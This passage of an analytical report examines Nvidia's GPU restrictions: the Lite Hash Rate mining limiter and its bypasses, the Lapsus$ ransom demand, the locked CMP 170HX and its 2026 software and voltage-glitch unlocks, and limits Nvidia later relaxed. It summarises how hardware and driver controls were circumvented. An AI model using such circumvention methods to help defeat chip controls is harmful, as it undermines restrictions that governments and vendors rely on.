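The failure was therefore in the driver's method of recognising mining. The signatures and the minimum driver version still guaranteed that each card ran Nvidia's genuine limiter, but miners had learned how much Ethereum mining they could do without triggering it.

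Miners could also use the capacity that the limiter left idle. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* explains that before 2022, the only way to fully use an LHR card was to mine two cryptocurrencies at once. The driver limited only Ethereum mining, so the card could spend the rest of its time on another coin.

The following table shows how the partial bypass affected the speeds of three cards, in MH/s. The full speeds come from Smith and Cutress, and the other columns are calculated as 50% and 70% of them.

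| Card | Full speed | With the limiter | With the partial bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | 60 | 30 | 42 |
| RTX 3070 | 62 | 31 | 43 |
| RTX 3080 | 98 | 49 | 69 |

Recovering 70% of the hash rate was enough to weaken the case for buying a mining card. If a limited RTX 3080 still used 224 watts, it would produce about 0.22 MH/s per watt without the bypass and about 0.31 with the partial bypass, compared with 0.27 for the CMP 90HX. The comparison is rough because a card that mines more slowly probably uses less power. But after August 2021, a miner could again buy a gaming card that was more efficient than the 90HX and easier to resell.

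### The Lapsus$ theft

On 23 February 2022 Nvidia learned that intruders had broken into its network. They had obtained login details and tricked their way past a second security check. They took confidential information, including source code, and published some of it.

The hacking group Lapsus$ was responsible. It claimed to have about a terabyte of data, including the source code of Nvidia's drivers and firmware, according to AleksandarK's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code*. The group demanded that Nvidia remove the LHR limiter from its software and threatened to publish a folder that presumably contained confidential hardware designs. It said it wanted to help miners and gamers. It was also trying to sell what it called a full bypass for the second version of the limiter.

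The group's first release contained more than 400,000 files, mostly source code, but there is no good evidence that the group had a working bypass. PC Gamer reported that the hackers had apparently been unable to publish one before police arrested several suspected members. Other people were offering fake LHR bypasses that contained malware, so an offer alone was weak evidence that a bypass worked.

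Nvidia did not publicly respond to the demand and kept the limiter in place. This is only modest evidence that it was willing to defend the restriction, because giving in to blackmail would have had drawbacks whatever Nvidia thought of the limiter.

The thieves attacked Nvidia's own network, where the company kept information about how the layers of the GPU worked, so they did not need to defeat any of those layers. Source code could have shown them exactly what the limiter measured and how it reacted, but they would still have needed Nvidia's private key to sign altered firmware.

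### The full bypass

In May 2022 NiceHash released mining software that could restore full Ethereum speed on most LHR cards. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* listed two exceptions, the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB version of the RTX 3080. Both had come out that January, so Nvidia had probably improved the limiter on its newest cards.

The Polish site Benchmark.pl tested the software on an RTX 3080 Ti and measured 117 MH/s, compared with 85–88 MH/s before. The earlier speed was already about three quarters of the full rate, far above the 50% that Nvidia had intended, so the gain was roughly a third. Results varied on other cards, and some RTX 3060 owners reported no improvement, according to PC Gamer. The bypass worked only for Ethereum's algorithm.

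NiceHash does not appear to have explained its method. Because the bypass was part of an ordinary mining program, the most likely point of failure was again the driver's detection of mining, not the signatures or fuses. The source code stolen by Lapsus$ may have helped, since the release came a little over two months after the theft. But nobody has shown a connection, and NiceHash had been working on bypassing the limiter since at least the previous August.

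It therefore took outsiders about eleven weeks to recover part of the LHR cards' speed and almost a year to recover all of it. Nvidia's mistake had undone much of the original limiter in less than three weeks.

### AMD's refusal

Nvidia's rival AMD decided not to restrict mining. In March 2021, soon after Nvidia's faulty driver appeared, AMD product manager Nish Neelalojanan told PC Gamer in an interview, "We will not be blocking any workload, not just mining for that matter." TechPowerUp's *AMD Confirms it Won't Block any Workloads on its Graphics Cards* (2021) quotes the interview.

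AMD did not restrict mining on its cards, and it had less need to than Nvidia because its latest cards were less useful for mining. They relied on a large cache, which is fast on-chip memory that holds data a program is likely to need again. This works well for games but badly for mining Ethereum, which requires random reads from a dataset much too big for the cache. AMD's top card, the RX 6900 XT, mined at about 54 MH/s, no faster than its older and much smaller RX 5700 XT. Nvidia's RTX 3090 could reach 120 MH/s.

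AMD's refusal to limit mining on its own cards also gave miners an alternative to Nvidia's limited ones. This would normally have cost Nvidia many sales, but it hardly mattered in 2021 because neither company could make enough cards to meet demand.

### What Nvidia gained

The limiter could make mining less profitable but could not stop it. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could make about $5 a day in profit. At that rate, a card bought for $329 would pay for itself in 66 days. That would rise to 132 days if the limiter halved the profit, or 94 days if it cut the profit by 30%. Most buyers actually paid more than $329, and mining income changed constantly. But the difference between two months and four would have mattered a great deal to a miner who expected the boom to last only a few months.

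Nvidia quickly moved its production to limited cards. In the quarter that ended on 1 August 2021, more than 80% of the GeForce RTX 30 cards it shipped had the limiter, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*. This figure doesn't show who bought the cards. TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* took it as a sign that most had gone to gamers, but miners could also buy limited cards and, from August, run them at 70% of full mining speed.

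By early 2022 nearly all of Nvidia's desktop cards of that generation had the limiter, yet Nvidia still told investors in its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* that it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand for its GPUs. The SEC had described much the same problem in its case concerning 2017. The limiter detected mining on each card but, as far as is known, did not report it to Nvidia.

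Sales of mining cards are easier to measure. Nvidia expected to sell $400 million of CMPs in the quarter to August 2021 but sold $266 million. Sales fell to $105 million the next quarter and $24 million the quarter after. The total for the financial year was $550 million, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue.

PC Gamer's *Nvidia's latest earnings report contains some good news for gamers* (2022) saw the fall as a sign that mining demand was fading. That probably explains part of it, but ether, Ethereum's currency, reached a record price in November 2021, after CMP sales had dropped sharply. Many miners may have preferred gaming cards, which they could partly unlock and later resell. If so, the limiter failed at one of its main commercial purposes within a few months.

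The limiter may have done better at keeping cards for gamers during the worst of the shortage. The new LHR cards were much worse for mining for the first eleven weeks, and they still had a significant handicap for most of the following year. Some miners must have bought fewer of them as a result, but nobody can say how many, since there is no record of what miners would have bought without the limiter.

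The restriction also cost Nvidia few sales, because gamers were waiting to buy almost every card that a miner turned down. Nvidia's gaming revenue rose 61% in that financial year, to $12.5 billion. The limiter therefore shows that Nvidia will restrict a chip when it has other buyers, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do if a restriction left it with unsold chips.

The limiter also did not have to last long, because Ethereum's developers had been planning for years to switch to a system that did not need miners. The switch happened in September 2022, about four months after NiceHash's full bypass, and Nvidia removed the limiter the following month.

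## Mining cards locked against other computing: the CMP 170HX

Besides using the Lite Hash Rate limiter to keep miners from buying gaming cards, Nvidia had to keep other customers from buying one of its mining cards, the CMP 170HX. The card, released in 2021, used the same GA100 chip as the A100, then Nvidia's best data-centre GPU. Nvidia limited it so heavily that it was good for little except mining. Most of the limits held for almost five years, until hobbyists removed them in 2026.

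### The top of the mining line

Nvidia had sold dedicated mining cards since the P106-100 in June 2017. The CMP line began in early 2021 with the 30HX and 40HX, followed by the 50HX and 90HX that spring and the 170HX in the third quarter. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) gives average 2021 prices of about $600 to $1,700 for the first four cards and $4,000 to $5,000 for the 170HX. *Nvidia CMP 170HX cryptomining flagship listed at US$4,500* (Tyson, 2021) reports that a shop in Dubai had 866 170HX cards in stock.

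Nvidia did not publish how many cards it sold. Xing divided the line's $550 million of revenue by those prices and estimated sales of 460,000 to 640,000 cards, of which 12,000 to 37,000 were 170HXs. The range depends on guesses about each model's share of the revenue. The true numbers are probably higher, because dealers would have paid Nvidia less than the shop price.

The 170HX mined Ethereum at about 164 MH/s and used 250 watts. Tyson compared it with a GeForce RTX 3090, which mined at 110 MH/s and used about 300 watts. One of Tyson's readers replied that two RTX 3080s would mine faster and cost less than £1,400, which was true only if the cards had no limiter and were bought at list price during a shortage. Two fully limited RTX 3080s would have mined at 98 MH/s. The limiter on gaming cards therefore helped Nvidia charge $4,500 for a mining card.

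### What Nvidia held back

Nvidia's most effective limit slowed down a single instruction, the fused multiply-add (FMA), which multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Neural network calculations consist mostly of this step, and scientific programs rely on it too. *All GB/s without FLOPS* (niconiconi, 2023) reports a measured single-precision FMA speed of 0.39 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) for the card, slower than a GPU from fifteen years earlier.

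The card's unrestricted speed is 12.6 TFLOPS, half the 25 TFLOPS given in the same article. The higher figure comes from counting 128 single-precision cores in each of the chip's 70 active processing blocks, as in Nvidia's gaming chips of that generation, but the GA100 has 64 per block. That makes 4,480 cores, each of which can do one multiplication and one addition 1.41 billion times a second, or 12.6 TFLOPS. A benchmark of unlocked cards in 2026 measured the same speed. Nvidia had therefore cut FMA to about 1/32 of its normal speed, much as it had long done to double precision on GeForce cards.

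Double precision was also slow on the 170HX, at about 0.18 TFLOPS, although the active hardware should have reached 6.3. The chip's matrix units, which perform most of the AI computation on an A100, gave no useful speed in either niconiconi's or Xing's tests.

Nvidia also limited the memory, selling one version of the card with 8 GB and another with 10 GB. According to Ernicke, in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*, the 8 GB version physically contains 80 GB, in five stacks beside the chip, but Nvidia had turned off nine tenths of it.

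The connection to the host computer carried only 0.85 GB per second, about 1/1,600 of the speed at which the card could read its own memory. Nvidia imposed part of this limit in the chip or its firmware and part by leaving components off the circuit board. It also left off the components for direct NVLink connections to other GPUs. Like the other CMPs, the card had no video outputs.

### Why mining hardly suffered

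In niconiconi's tests, the 170HX read 1,355 GB per second from its memory, enough for about 165 million Ethereum hashes per second at about 8 kilobytes per hash. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's CMP170HX in the Wild With 164 MHps of Ethereum Mining Performance* reported almost exactly that speed when the card first surfaced in 2021. The card was mining as fast as its memory allowed, so faster arithmetic would not have increased its mining speed.

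The other limits didn't matter to miners either. Mining uses integer arithmetic, which Nvidia left at a respectable 12.5 trillion operations per second. The mining dataset fitted easily into 8 GB, and miners were used to narrow connections.

The CMP 170HX's restriction is about as close as a real product gets to McAfee's ideal, since it left mining almost unaffected while making the card nearly useless to an AI company. It was also simpler than the limit on gaming cards, which had to detect mining. The slowed instructions were slow in every program, so Nvidia did not need to work out what the owner was doing.

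### Avoiding the slow instruction

A program can avoid the slow instruction by multiplying and adding in two separate steps. This takes twice as many instructions, so the most the program could reach on this card is half of 12.6 TFLOPS, or 6.3. niconiconi measured 6.25, which means that Nvidia had not slowed ordinary addition and multiplication.

This was enough for some programs. FluidX3D simulates the flow of liquids and gases, and its speed depends mainly on memory. After niconiconi changed two lines of its code, it ran more than three times as fast on the 170HX and reached 90% of the speed of an A100 with 40 GB. Few other programs are so easy to change. Many scientific libraries have FMA built into code that users can't easily edit, and splitting FMA into two steps also changes how the computer rounds its results.

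Xing tried the same workaround on AI in 2025, using a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which fitted into 8 GB of memory. Single-precision speed rose from 0.39 to about 6.2 TFLOPS. Even so, the card processed users' prompts at only 14–45% of the speed Xing expected from an unrestricted card with the same number of processing blocks. Generating answers was less affected because it depends more on memory, and it ran at 50–78% of the expected speed when the model's weights were compressed.

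Xing found no way to recover double precision. In half precision (FP16), the AI toolkit PyTorch reached about 6.3 TFLOPS on the card, although simpler test programs suggested that the hardware could reach up to 50.

One of Xing's aims was to ease the shortage of GPUs in mainland China, where the United States had barred Nvidia from selling the A100 since August 2022. Second-hand 170HXs were on sale there for a few hundred dollars. They were a poor substitute in 2025 because the workaround left the cards with only 8 GB of memory, and a slow connection made it hard to combine several of them.

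### Software restores 64 GB

In 2023 niconiconi thought that nobody would get round the limits in the foreseeable future by modifying the card's firmware, because Nvidia signs it. In the summer of 2026 the programmer Amogh Munikote modified Nvidia's Linux driver instead, which restored most of the card's arithmetic and much of its memory. Owners did not need to solder anything and could reverse the change, according to *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026).

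Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reported that the hack raised the 8 GB version of the card to 64 GB and the 10 GB version to 40 GB. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* mentioned up to 80 GB on some 10 GB cards. That figure is misleading because, according to Popular AI, an experimental version of the hack could make such a card report 80 GB, but programs froze or failed when they tried to use more than about 40 GB.

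The best measurements come from someone who rented eight unlocked cards in July 2026. A user posted the results in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. The table below compares them with the earlier results from niconiconi and Xing.

| | As sold | After the software unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Usable memory (8 GB version) | 8 GB | 64 GB |
| Single precision (FP32) | 0.39 TFLOPS | 12.6 TFLOPS |
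| Double precision (FP64) | 0.18 TFLOPS | 11.6 TFLOPS |
| Half precision (FP16) in PyTorch | 6.3 TFLOPS | 162.7 TFLOPS |

The eight cards differed by less than 2.5%, and all passed a check of their full 64 GB. The half-precision result matters most for AI, and it shows that the matrix units were working again. The double-precision result is higher than the ordinary cores could achieve, so it probably also came from the matrix units, which support that format on the GA100.

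Two limits remained, one on 8-bit integer arithmetic and one on the connection to the host computer. Arithmetic on 8-bit integers, which can make trained AI models run faster, ran at 44 trillion operations per second, about a quarter of the half-precision speed. On an A100, it is twice as fast as half precision. Owners could mostly avoid this limit by storing their models in a different format. The host connection, which was harder to work around, still carried only about 1 GB per second on these cards.

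Even so, the eight cards together ran GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter language model, at 30 tokens (pieces of words) per second, and a single card ran a 72-billion-parameter model at 27. Neither run would have been possible with 8 GB per card.

The slow connection mattered when cards had to exchange a lot of data. When two cards split every calculation in the 72-billion-parameter model, they read a prompt of about 4,000 tokens at less than half the speed of one card. When each card instead held half of the model's layers and passed its results to the other, they lost almost no speed. The benchmark covered only running trained models. Training a large model usually requires GPUs to exchange far more data, so the slow connection would probably hinder training much more.

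### A hardware modification reaches 80 GB

On 10 November 2026 a hardware researcher known as Kate published a modification that went further. The protection around the chip's factory settings failed, so Kate could permanently enable working parts that Nvidia had disabled. Nine of the ten 8 GB cards Kate examined had 80 GB of usable memory, and the tenth had 64 GB.

The modification also restored processing blocks that the software could not. The GA100 has 128 of these blocks. Nvidia enables 108 on an A100 and had left 70 enabled on the $4,500 mining card. Leong (2026), in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*, reported between 120 and 126 working blocks on the modified cards, more than Nvidia enables on an A100.

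In Kate's half-precision test, the modified card reached 85.9 TFLOPS, compared with 72.5 for an A100 and 50.1 for a mining card with only the software unlock. Its lead over the A100 is about 18%, close to the gain expected from the extra blocks. But Amir (2026) cautioned in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* that the claim that the card beats an A100 rests on a single benchmark. That test did not use the matrix units, and it is a poor guide to how fast the card runs a language model, which also depends on memory bandwidth.

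Sources disagree about the remaining limits. HardverFokusz.hu's *80 GB VRAM-ra hackelték az Nvidia bányászkártyáját* (2026) reported that the modification also enabled a modern host connection, error-correcting memory and NVLink. A later, more detailed account from Popular AI says that the faster host connection and NVLink can require further work on the circuit board and extra software. The parts Nvidia left off the board were therefore a useful second barrier, although anyone with enough skill can add them.

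The modification was cheap but laborious. Leong put the cost of the equipment at $8 to $10. According to Ernicke, each card needs soldering and between one and 48 hours of repeated attempts, and a mistake can ruin the card. Popular AI reported that a hobbyist had reached 80 GB and 126 working blocks within five days of Kate's publication, after a little under 15 hours of work, some of it done with AI coding tools. Later in November, some owners succeeded and others failed.

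Petrie expects that attacks on a chip's hardware might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. The equipment used here was very cheap. Repeating the work is still an obstacle, because someone with a thousand cards would have to solder each one and accept that some would fail. That might not stop a government or a large smuggling operation, which could hire people to do it. However, the GA100 dates from 2020, and an attack on it might not work on the H100, which has a newer security processor.

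### Faulty chips or a deliberate limit

Chipmakers often sell partly defective chips as cheaper products, with the faulty parts turned off. Tom's Hardware described the 170HX as such a product, made from GA100 chips that were not good enough for an A100. Nvidia had given a similar explanation for the CMP line in general.

Nvidia must have slowed the arithmetic deliberately, because a manufacturing defect would not slow the same instruction to 1/32 of its speed on every card and leave ordinary addition unaffected.

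It is less clear why Nvidia turned off memory and processing blocks. On nine of Kate's ten cards, the memory that Nvidia had turned off worked, and so did at least fifty of the processing blocks. It seems unlikely that Nvidia turned off so much because it was broken. But the chips may have failed a test for a problem that an owner would not notice in a few days, such as high power use or poor long-term reliability. Ernicke concluded that the results can't show whether defects, market segmentation or both explain the limits on a particular card. Ten cards are also too few to represent the thousands that Nvidia sold.

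Either way, Nvidia locked the extra memory instead of removing it, probably because locking was cheaper. The memory sits in the same package as the chip, and Nvidia may already have attached it by the time it decided which chips would become mining cards. Every buyer therefore got hardware that would be worth far more than the locked card if someone could unlock it.

### Five years of prices

The card's price followed first the value of mining and then the value of the hidden memory. These are approximate prices for one card:

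| Date | Price | Condition of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | $4,500–5,000 | Ethereum mining still profitable |
| October 2023 | $400–500 | Mining over, cards sold off in China |
| Mid-2026, before the software unlock | $150–250 | Little demand |
| Day of the software unlock | $600 | News spreading |
| Following weeks | $1,100–1,300 | Buyers wanted the card for AI |
| November 2026 | $2,500 | Hardware modification published |

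The prices around the time of the software unlock come mostly from buyers in the Nvidia forum thread, so they are anecdotal. One buyer had heard of many people who paid $500 to $600 on Alibaba before the sellers told them to pay double or cancel. The November figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU*, which valued an A100 with 80 GB at $20,000.

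The lock succeeded as a commercial restriction. Nvidia sold miners a chip without losing A100 sales to it when those sales mattered most. Ethereum mining ended in September 2022, about a year after the 170HX came out, and the A100's best years as a product were over well before 2026. The limiter on gaming cards, by contrast, was first bypassed after about eleven weeks.

The five years are weaker evidence of how strong the protection was, because nobody knows how many people tried to break it before 2026. Niconiconi and Xing both published careful work on the card, but they looked for ways to use it despite its limits and did not try to remove them. Tom's Hardware linked the new interest in old mining cards to the high prices of memory and graphics cards in 2026. Because 64 GB of fast memory had become valuable and a card cost about $200, people had a strong reason to try and little to lose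 if they ruined one. The hardware modification came only about four months after the software unlock.

The incentive to attack the lock therefore grew long after Nvidia had lost its reason to maintain it. A seller can accept that because its limit only has to last while the products compete, but a rule on AI chips might have to last as long as the chips are useful. Five years after its release, the 170HX could still run large language models, using hardware that Nvidia had meant to keep owners from using.

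HardverFokusz.hu reported that Kate informed Nvidia about the weakness before publishing it, but it is unclear how Nvidia responded. The company has few good options for cards it has already sold. It could make future drivers refuse unlocked cards, but owners could keep their current drivers, as miners did in 2021. It can't undo the permanent changes that Kate and others made to the chips. Munikote stopped working on the software unlock in late November, and other developers have continued it.

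## Restrictions Nvidia relaxed or removed

Outsiders removed the limits on the 170HX, but Nvidia has lifted some restrictions itself. In 2021 it began letting owners use GeForce cards in virtual machines, and in 2022 it switched off the Lite Hash Rate limiter. Since 2020 it has also raised the number of videos that GeForce cards can encode at once from two to twelve. Nvidia said little about its reasons, so the best evidence of them is the timing of each change and what the company continued to restrict.

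### The end of the Lite Hash Rate limiter

Ethereum stopped using miners on 15 September 2022. Four weeks later, owners of LHR cards reported that Nvidia's newest Windows driver, version 522.25, let them mine at full speed. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) noted that Nvidia had not mentioned the change in the release notes. Shilov (2022), in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, reported the same of a new Linux driver.

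PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed the change with a test on an RTX 3080 Ti. Since nobody could mine Ethereum any more, the tester mined Ethereum Classic, a much smaller currency with a nearly identical algorithm, whose mining the limiter also slowed. The card reached 75 MH/s with an older driver and just over 103 MH/s with the new one, about 37% faster.

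The Reddit user who first reported the change saw the same GPU model's speed double to 112 MH/s. PC Gamer's gain was probably smaller because its mining program already partly bypassed the limiter. PC Gamer's card started at nearly three quarters of the full rate, although the limiter was supposed to allow only half.

TechPowerUp called the removal a last-ditch effort to clear unsold RTX 30 cards. Nvidia did have cards to clear. Its gaming revenue for the quarter was $1.57 billion, 51% less than a year earlier, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Blames Crypto Crash For Sagging GPU Sales*. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told investors that the fall was partly due to "channel inventory corrections", meaning that shops and distributors were working through stock they already had (Insider Monkey, *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2022).

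But miners had no reason to buy that stock. PC Gamer responded to the theory by pointing out that mining had been hard to profit from for much of the year, even before Ethereum's switch, and that few miners were left to sell to. It estimated that a card using 300 watts would need about 600 MH/s to come close to breaking even on Ethereum Classic, almost six times what the unrestricted RTX 3080 Ti achieved. The threshold depends on the price of electricity, but few people probably had power cheap enough to make up the difference.

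The timing also counts against the theory. Nvidia's gaming revenue had already dropped to $2.04 billion in the previous quarter, when miners were still mining Ethereum. If Nvidia had wanted them to buy its surplus, it would have lifted the limiter then and told them. TechPowerUp itself doubted that the change would help sales, because miners were selling off their used cards. At most, Nvidia may have liked the idea that its cards would be ready if another cryptocurrency took off, a possibility Shilov raised.

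A better explanation is that Nvidia's reasons for the limiter had gone. Nvidia had used it to steer miners towards its CMP mining cards, which brought in $105 million in the quarter to October 2021. A year later, CMP revenue was "nominal", as it had been in the previous quarter, according to the analysts Jon Peddie Research. The mining-card business had therefore collapsed before Nvidia removed the limiter. The shortage of gaming cards, Nvidia's public reason for the limiter, had also turned into a glut.

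The bypasses don't explain the removal nearly as well. Mining software had restored full speed on most LHR cards in May 2022, and Nvidia left the limiter on for another five months. Even a bypassed limiter had some value to Nvidia while Ethereum mining lasted. Shilov thought it had made the cards somewhat less attractive to miners after several programs broke it, and noted that the unlocking tool for one smaller currency had to run with administrator rights, which could be a nuisance.

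Pressure from competitors explains even less, because Nvidia had extended its limiter to more cards two months after AMD refused to impose one.

Nvidia may have removed the limiter, rather than leaving it in place, to simplify its driver. One of Shilov's readers suggested that removing it left less code to maintain and avoided the risk that it might slow a program it wasn't meant to target. PC Gamer similarly called it "surplus code". The same driver added support for the new RTX 4090, according to Digital Trends, so Nvidia's engineers were already making large changes. The benefit of removing the limiter was probably small, but by October 2022 it outweighed the benefit of keeping it.

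### GeForce cards in virtual machines

For about seven years, Nvidia's GeForce driver would not work normally inside a virtual machine. The block first appeared in driver 337.88 in 2014, according to Looking Glass, an open-source project for people who run Windows in virtual machines. The driver checked whether it was running in a virtual machine and, if so, whether the card was on a list of models that Nvidia supported there. If the card was not listed, the driver did not load, and Windows displayed "Code 43", an error message for a faulty device.

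StorageReview's *NVIDIA Enables Beta Support For Virtualization On GeForce GPUs* explained that GeForce chips had always been capable of passthrough, which gives one virtual machine the use of a whole GPU. Nvidia had deliberately created the error for GeForce cards, and it did not occur on Tesla cards or on Quadro, the company's workstation line. StorageReview thought Nvidia wanted to keep GeForce customers separate from Tesla and Quadro customers, because enabling such features on cheap cards would reduce its sales of expensive ones.

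Nvidia imposed this limit on cards that people already owned, which it never did with the mining limiter. Owners could avoid the check by keeping an older driver, but only for a while, as with the 2017 licence ban.

Hobbyists soon learned to hide the virtual machine from the driver. *Trying to get VFIO working on my laptop* (Roy-Renaud, May 2016), a mailing list reply, described this as a known workaround for GeForce cards and added that Quadro cards did not need it. The block was a bigger obstacle for businesses, which had the same reasons to avoid this workaround as to avoid unofficial vGPU tools. They were also the customers who could afford a Quadro or a Tesla.

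Nvidia ended its block on GPU passthrough for GeForce cards on 30 March 2021 with driver 465.89. Its support article, reproduced in Casas's *NVIDIA Officially Enables GPU Passthrough On GeForce Graphics Cards*, gave two uses for the feature. Linux users could play Windows games in a virtual machine, and game developers could test their code on both systems with one computer. Nvidia did not say why it had prevented either use until then.

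The change covered desktop cards as old as the GTX 600 series, so people who had bought a card years earlier gained a function it had always been able to perform. Experienced users gained less. When one asked what was different, Kozicki (2021), in *NVIDIA has enabled GPU passthrough beta support for a Windows virtual machine*, named a commitment from Nvidia and no more need to hide the virtual machine. Unraid, which makes an operating system for home servers, also valued the commitment in *NVIDIA Adds Official Support for Virtualizing GeForce GPUs* (2021), because its customers no longer had to worry that a driver update would break their set-up.

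That may be why Nvidia announced this change. Most of the benefit came from the assurance, which would have had no effect if nobody had heard of it.

Nvidia gave up little by ending the block on GeForce passthrough, because it kept a more valuable restriction. A GeForce card could serve only one virtual machine, and the computer needed another GPU for its own operating system. Owners who wanted several virtual machines to share a card still had to buy a Tesla, a Quadro or another professional model. Sharing makes virtual desktops affordable, because a company can run 64 of them on one A16 but would have needed 64 GeForce cards with passthrough.

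The 2017 licence ban on GeForce cards in data centres also still applied. After March 2021, cloud companies no longer faced the Code 43 block, but the licence still did not allow them to rent out GeForce cards.

The block's weakness probably made it easier to give up, but hobbyists had been getting round it for at least five years by then, so its weakness doesn't explain the timing. There is little evidence that competitors or maintenance costs mattered. Nvidia's own account is plausible, if incomplete. Linux users who play games and developers who make them are ordinary GeForce customers, and the block annoyed them without adding many Quadro sales. In McAfee's terms, the block had begun to damage the product for its intended buyers.

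### From two video encodes to twelve

Nvidia's GPUs contain a separate circuit, called NVENC, that compresses video. People use it to broadcast a game, record one, or convert films on a home server for different devices. Each video that the circuit is compressing counts as one session, and Nvidia caps the number of sessions on GeForce cards. It has raised the cap four times:

| Simultaneous encodes on GeForce | When the limit applied |
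|---|---|
| 2 | Until spring 2020 |
| 3 | From April 2020 at the latest |
| 5 | From March 2023 |
| 8 | From March 2024 at the latest |
| 12 | Since December 2025 |

In April 2020, a user of the video editor Vegas Pro noticed that Nvidia's driver allowed a third session and wrote about it in *New Nvidia driver allows 3 Nvenc instances* (2020). TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Silently Increases GeForce NVENC Concurrent Sessions Limit to 3* (2020) reported the change two months later, comparing an old and a new copy of a table on Nvidia's website. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Enables More Encoding Streams on GeForce Consumer GPUs* (2023) reported the rise to five, and NVIDIA's *NVENC Application Note* (2024) gives the limit as eight.

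Nvidia probably made the latest increase in driver 591.44, released on 4 December 2025. Kayo33 noticed the new limit on Nvidia's site two weeks later (*Number of NVENC sessions*, 2025). vMix, which makes broadcasting software, then ran twelve encodes on an RTX 5070 and reported finding no mention of the increase in the release notes (*NVIDIA GeForce GPUs now support up to 12 NVENC hardware encodes*, 2025).

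The current edition of NVIDIA's *NVENC Application Note* still limits GeForce cards to twelve simultaneous encoding sessions. The limit applies to the whole computer, so three GeForce cards in one machine share twelve sessions. This prevents a company from building a cheap video server by filling a machine with GeForce cards. Most professional cards are limited only by their hardware.

The cap is a commercial choice. Nvidia sets out the rule under the heading "NVENC Licensing Policy" and states in the same document that the circuit can switch between many videos with a negligible loss of speed.

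Nvidia's measurements suggest that the cap used to keep encoders well below their capacity at lower quality settings. One encoder on an RTX 3090 can compress between 213 and 868 frames of high-definition H.264 video per second, depending on the quality setting, which is enough for three to fourteen live streams at 60 frames per second. When the card came out in 2020, the cap was three streams. One encoder on the newer RTX 5070 Ti can handle three to sixteen such streams, and the cap is now twelve. Someone who wants good quality will now usually run out of encoding speed before reaching the cap. The cap still matters for low frame rates, small pictures and machines with several cards.

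Bypasses were common here too. Techgage mentioned in 2020 that modified drivers had previously unlocked extra sessions, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Lifts Some Video Encoding Limitations from Consumer GPUs* described the method in 2023 as relatively simple. One of its readers pointed out that owners had to repeat the modification after every driver update. Nvidia has raised the cap gradually rather than abolishing it, which suggests that the bypasses did not convince the company that the cap was pointless.

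Maintenance costs can't be the reason either, since a driver that enforces a limit of twelve is no easier to maintain than one that enforces a limit of two.

Competition is a more promising explanation for the 2023 increase. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce users can now encode more simultaneous streams* noted that Intel's Arc cards and AMD's Radeon RX 7000 series had introduced hardware encoding for AV1, a newer video format, the year before. A reader of the Tom's Hardware article argued that Nvidia had noticed its cards compared poorly with Intel's, which were cheaper and had no artificial limit. TechSpot also reported that some professional Nvidia cards with a cap of three did not get the increase, so for a time a GeForce card could run more simultaneous encodes than those professional cards. That makes sense if Nvidia was worried about rival consumer cards, but is harder to explain if it had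 changed its mind about caps in general. However, the earlier rise from two to three came before Intel's cards existed.

Another likely reason is that GeForce customers had begun to need more encoding sessions. Another reader said that a player who broadcasts and records a game at the same time needs two, and that Windows' own recording feature often uses one more. Under a cap of two or three, some buyers had to modify cards that Nvidia sold for game streaming before they could stream properly. Raising the cap to five solved that problem and still left video companies a reason to buy professional cards. Techgage called unlimited encoding one of the lesser-known perks of a Quadro, which suggests that few people bought one for that alone, but Nvidia publishes no figures that would show whether this is true.

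### Limits that an update can lift

Nvidia could make all of these changes to cards it had already sold because the driver applied the limits. The deeper protection on later LHR cards blocked only old drivers, so Nvidia could still issue a new one with the limiter switched off. A limit deeper in the hardware would have been harder to withdraw. For instance, the RTX 4090's chip has three video encoders, but Nvidia enables only two of them on that card, and it raised the limit on encoding sessions without enabling the third.

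A driver update can add a limit as easily as remove one, and one added the virtual machine check in 2014, but owners can decline to install it. If another currency made GPU mining profitable again, people with LHR cards could stay on driver 522.25, which removed the mining limit, and Nvidia would have to build a new limit into new cards.

Nvidia removed the mining limiter and raised the encoding cap without announcing either change, so customers found out by testing their cards or checking a table on a website. A government that relied on a limit in Nvidia's driver would also have to test every new version, or require Nvidia to report changes in advance.

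### What Nvidia still restricts

Nvidia has been much less willing to relax limits on features that would make GeForce cards more useful in data centres. The licence ban and the paid vGPU licences remain. In December 2026, *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that an independent driver had enabled several functions that Nvidia's own driver withholds, even on consumer cards. One was SR-IOV, which makes one card appear to the computer as several devices so that virtual machines can share it. Nvidia had explicitly excluded SR-IOV when it lifted the Code 43 block five years earlier. Another was peer-to-peer transfer, which lets GPUs exchange data directly and is valuable when several work on one AI model.

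Nvidia also kept a limit on AI arithmetic. The matrix units in its GPUs multiply short numbers and add up the results in either 16 bits or, for greater accuracy, 32. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked*, GeForce cards from three generations run the 32-bit version at half the speed of the 16-bit version. Professional cards from the first two of those generations don't have this restriction.

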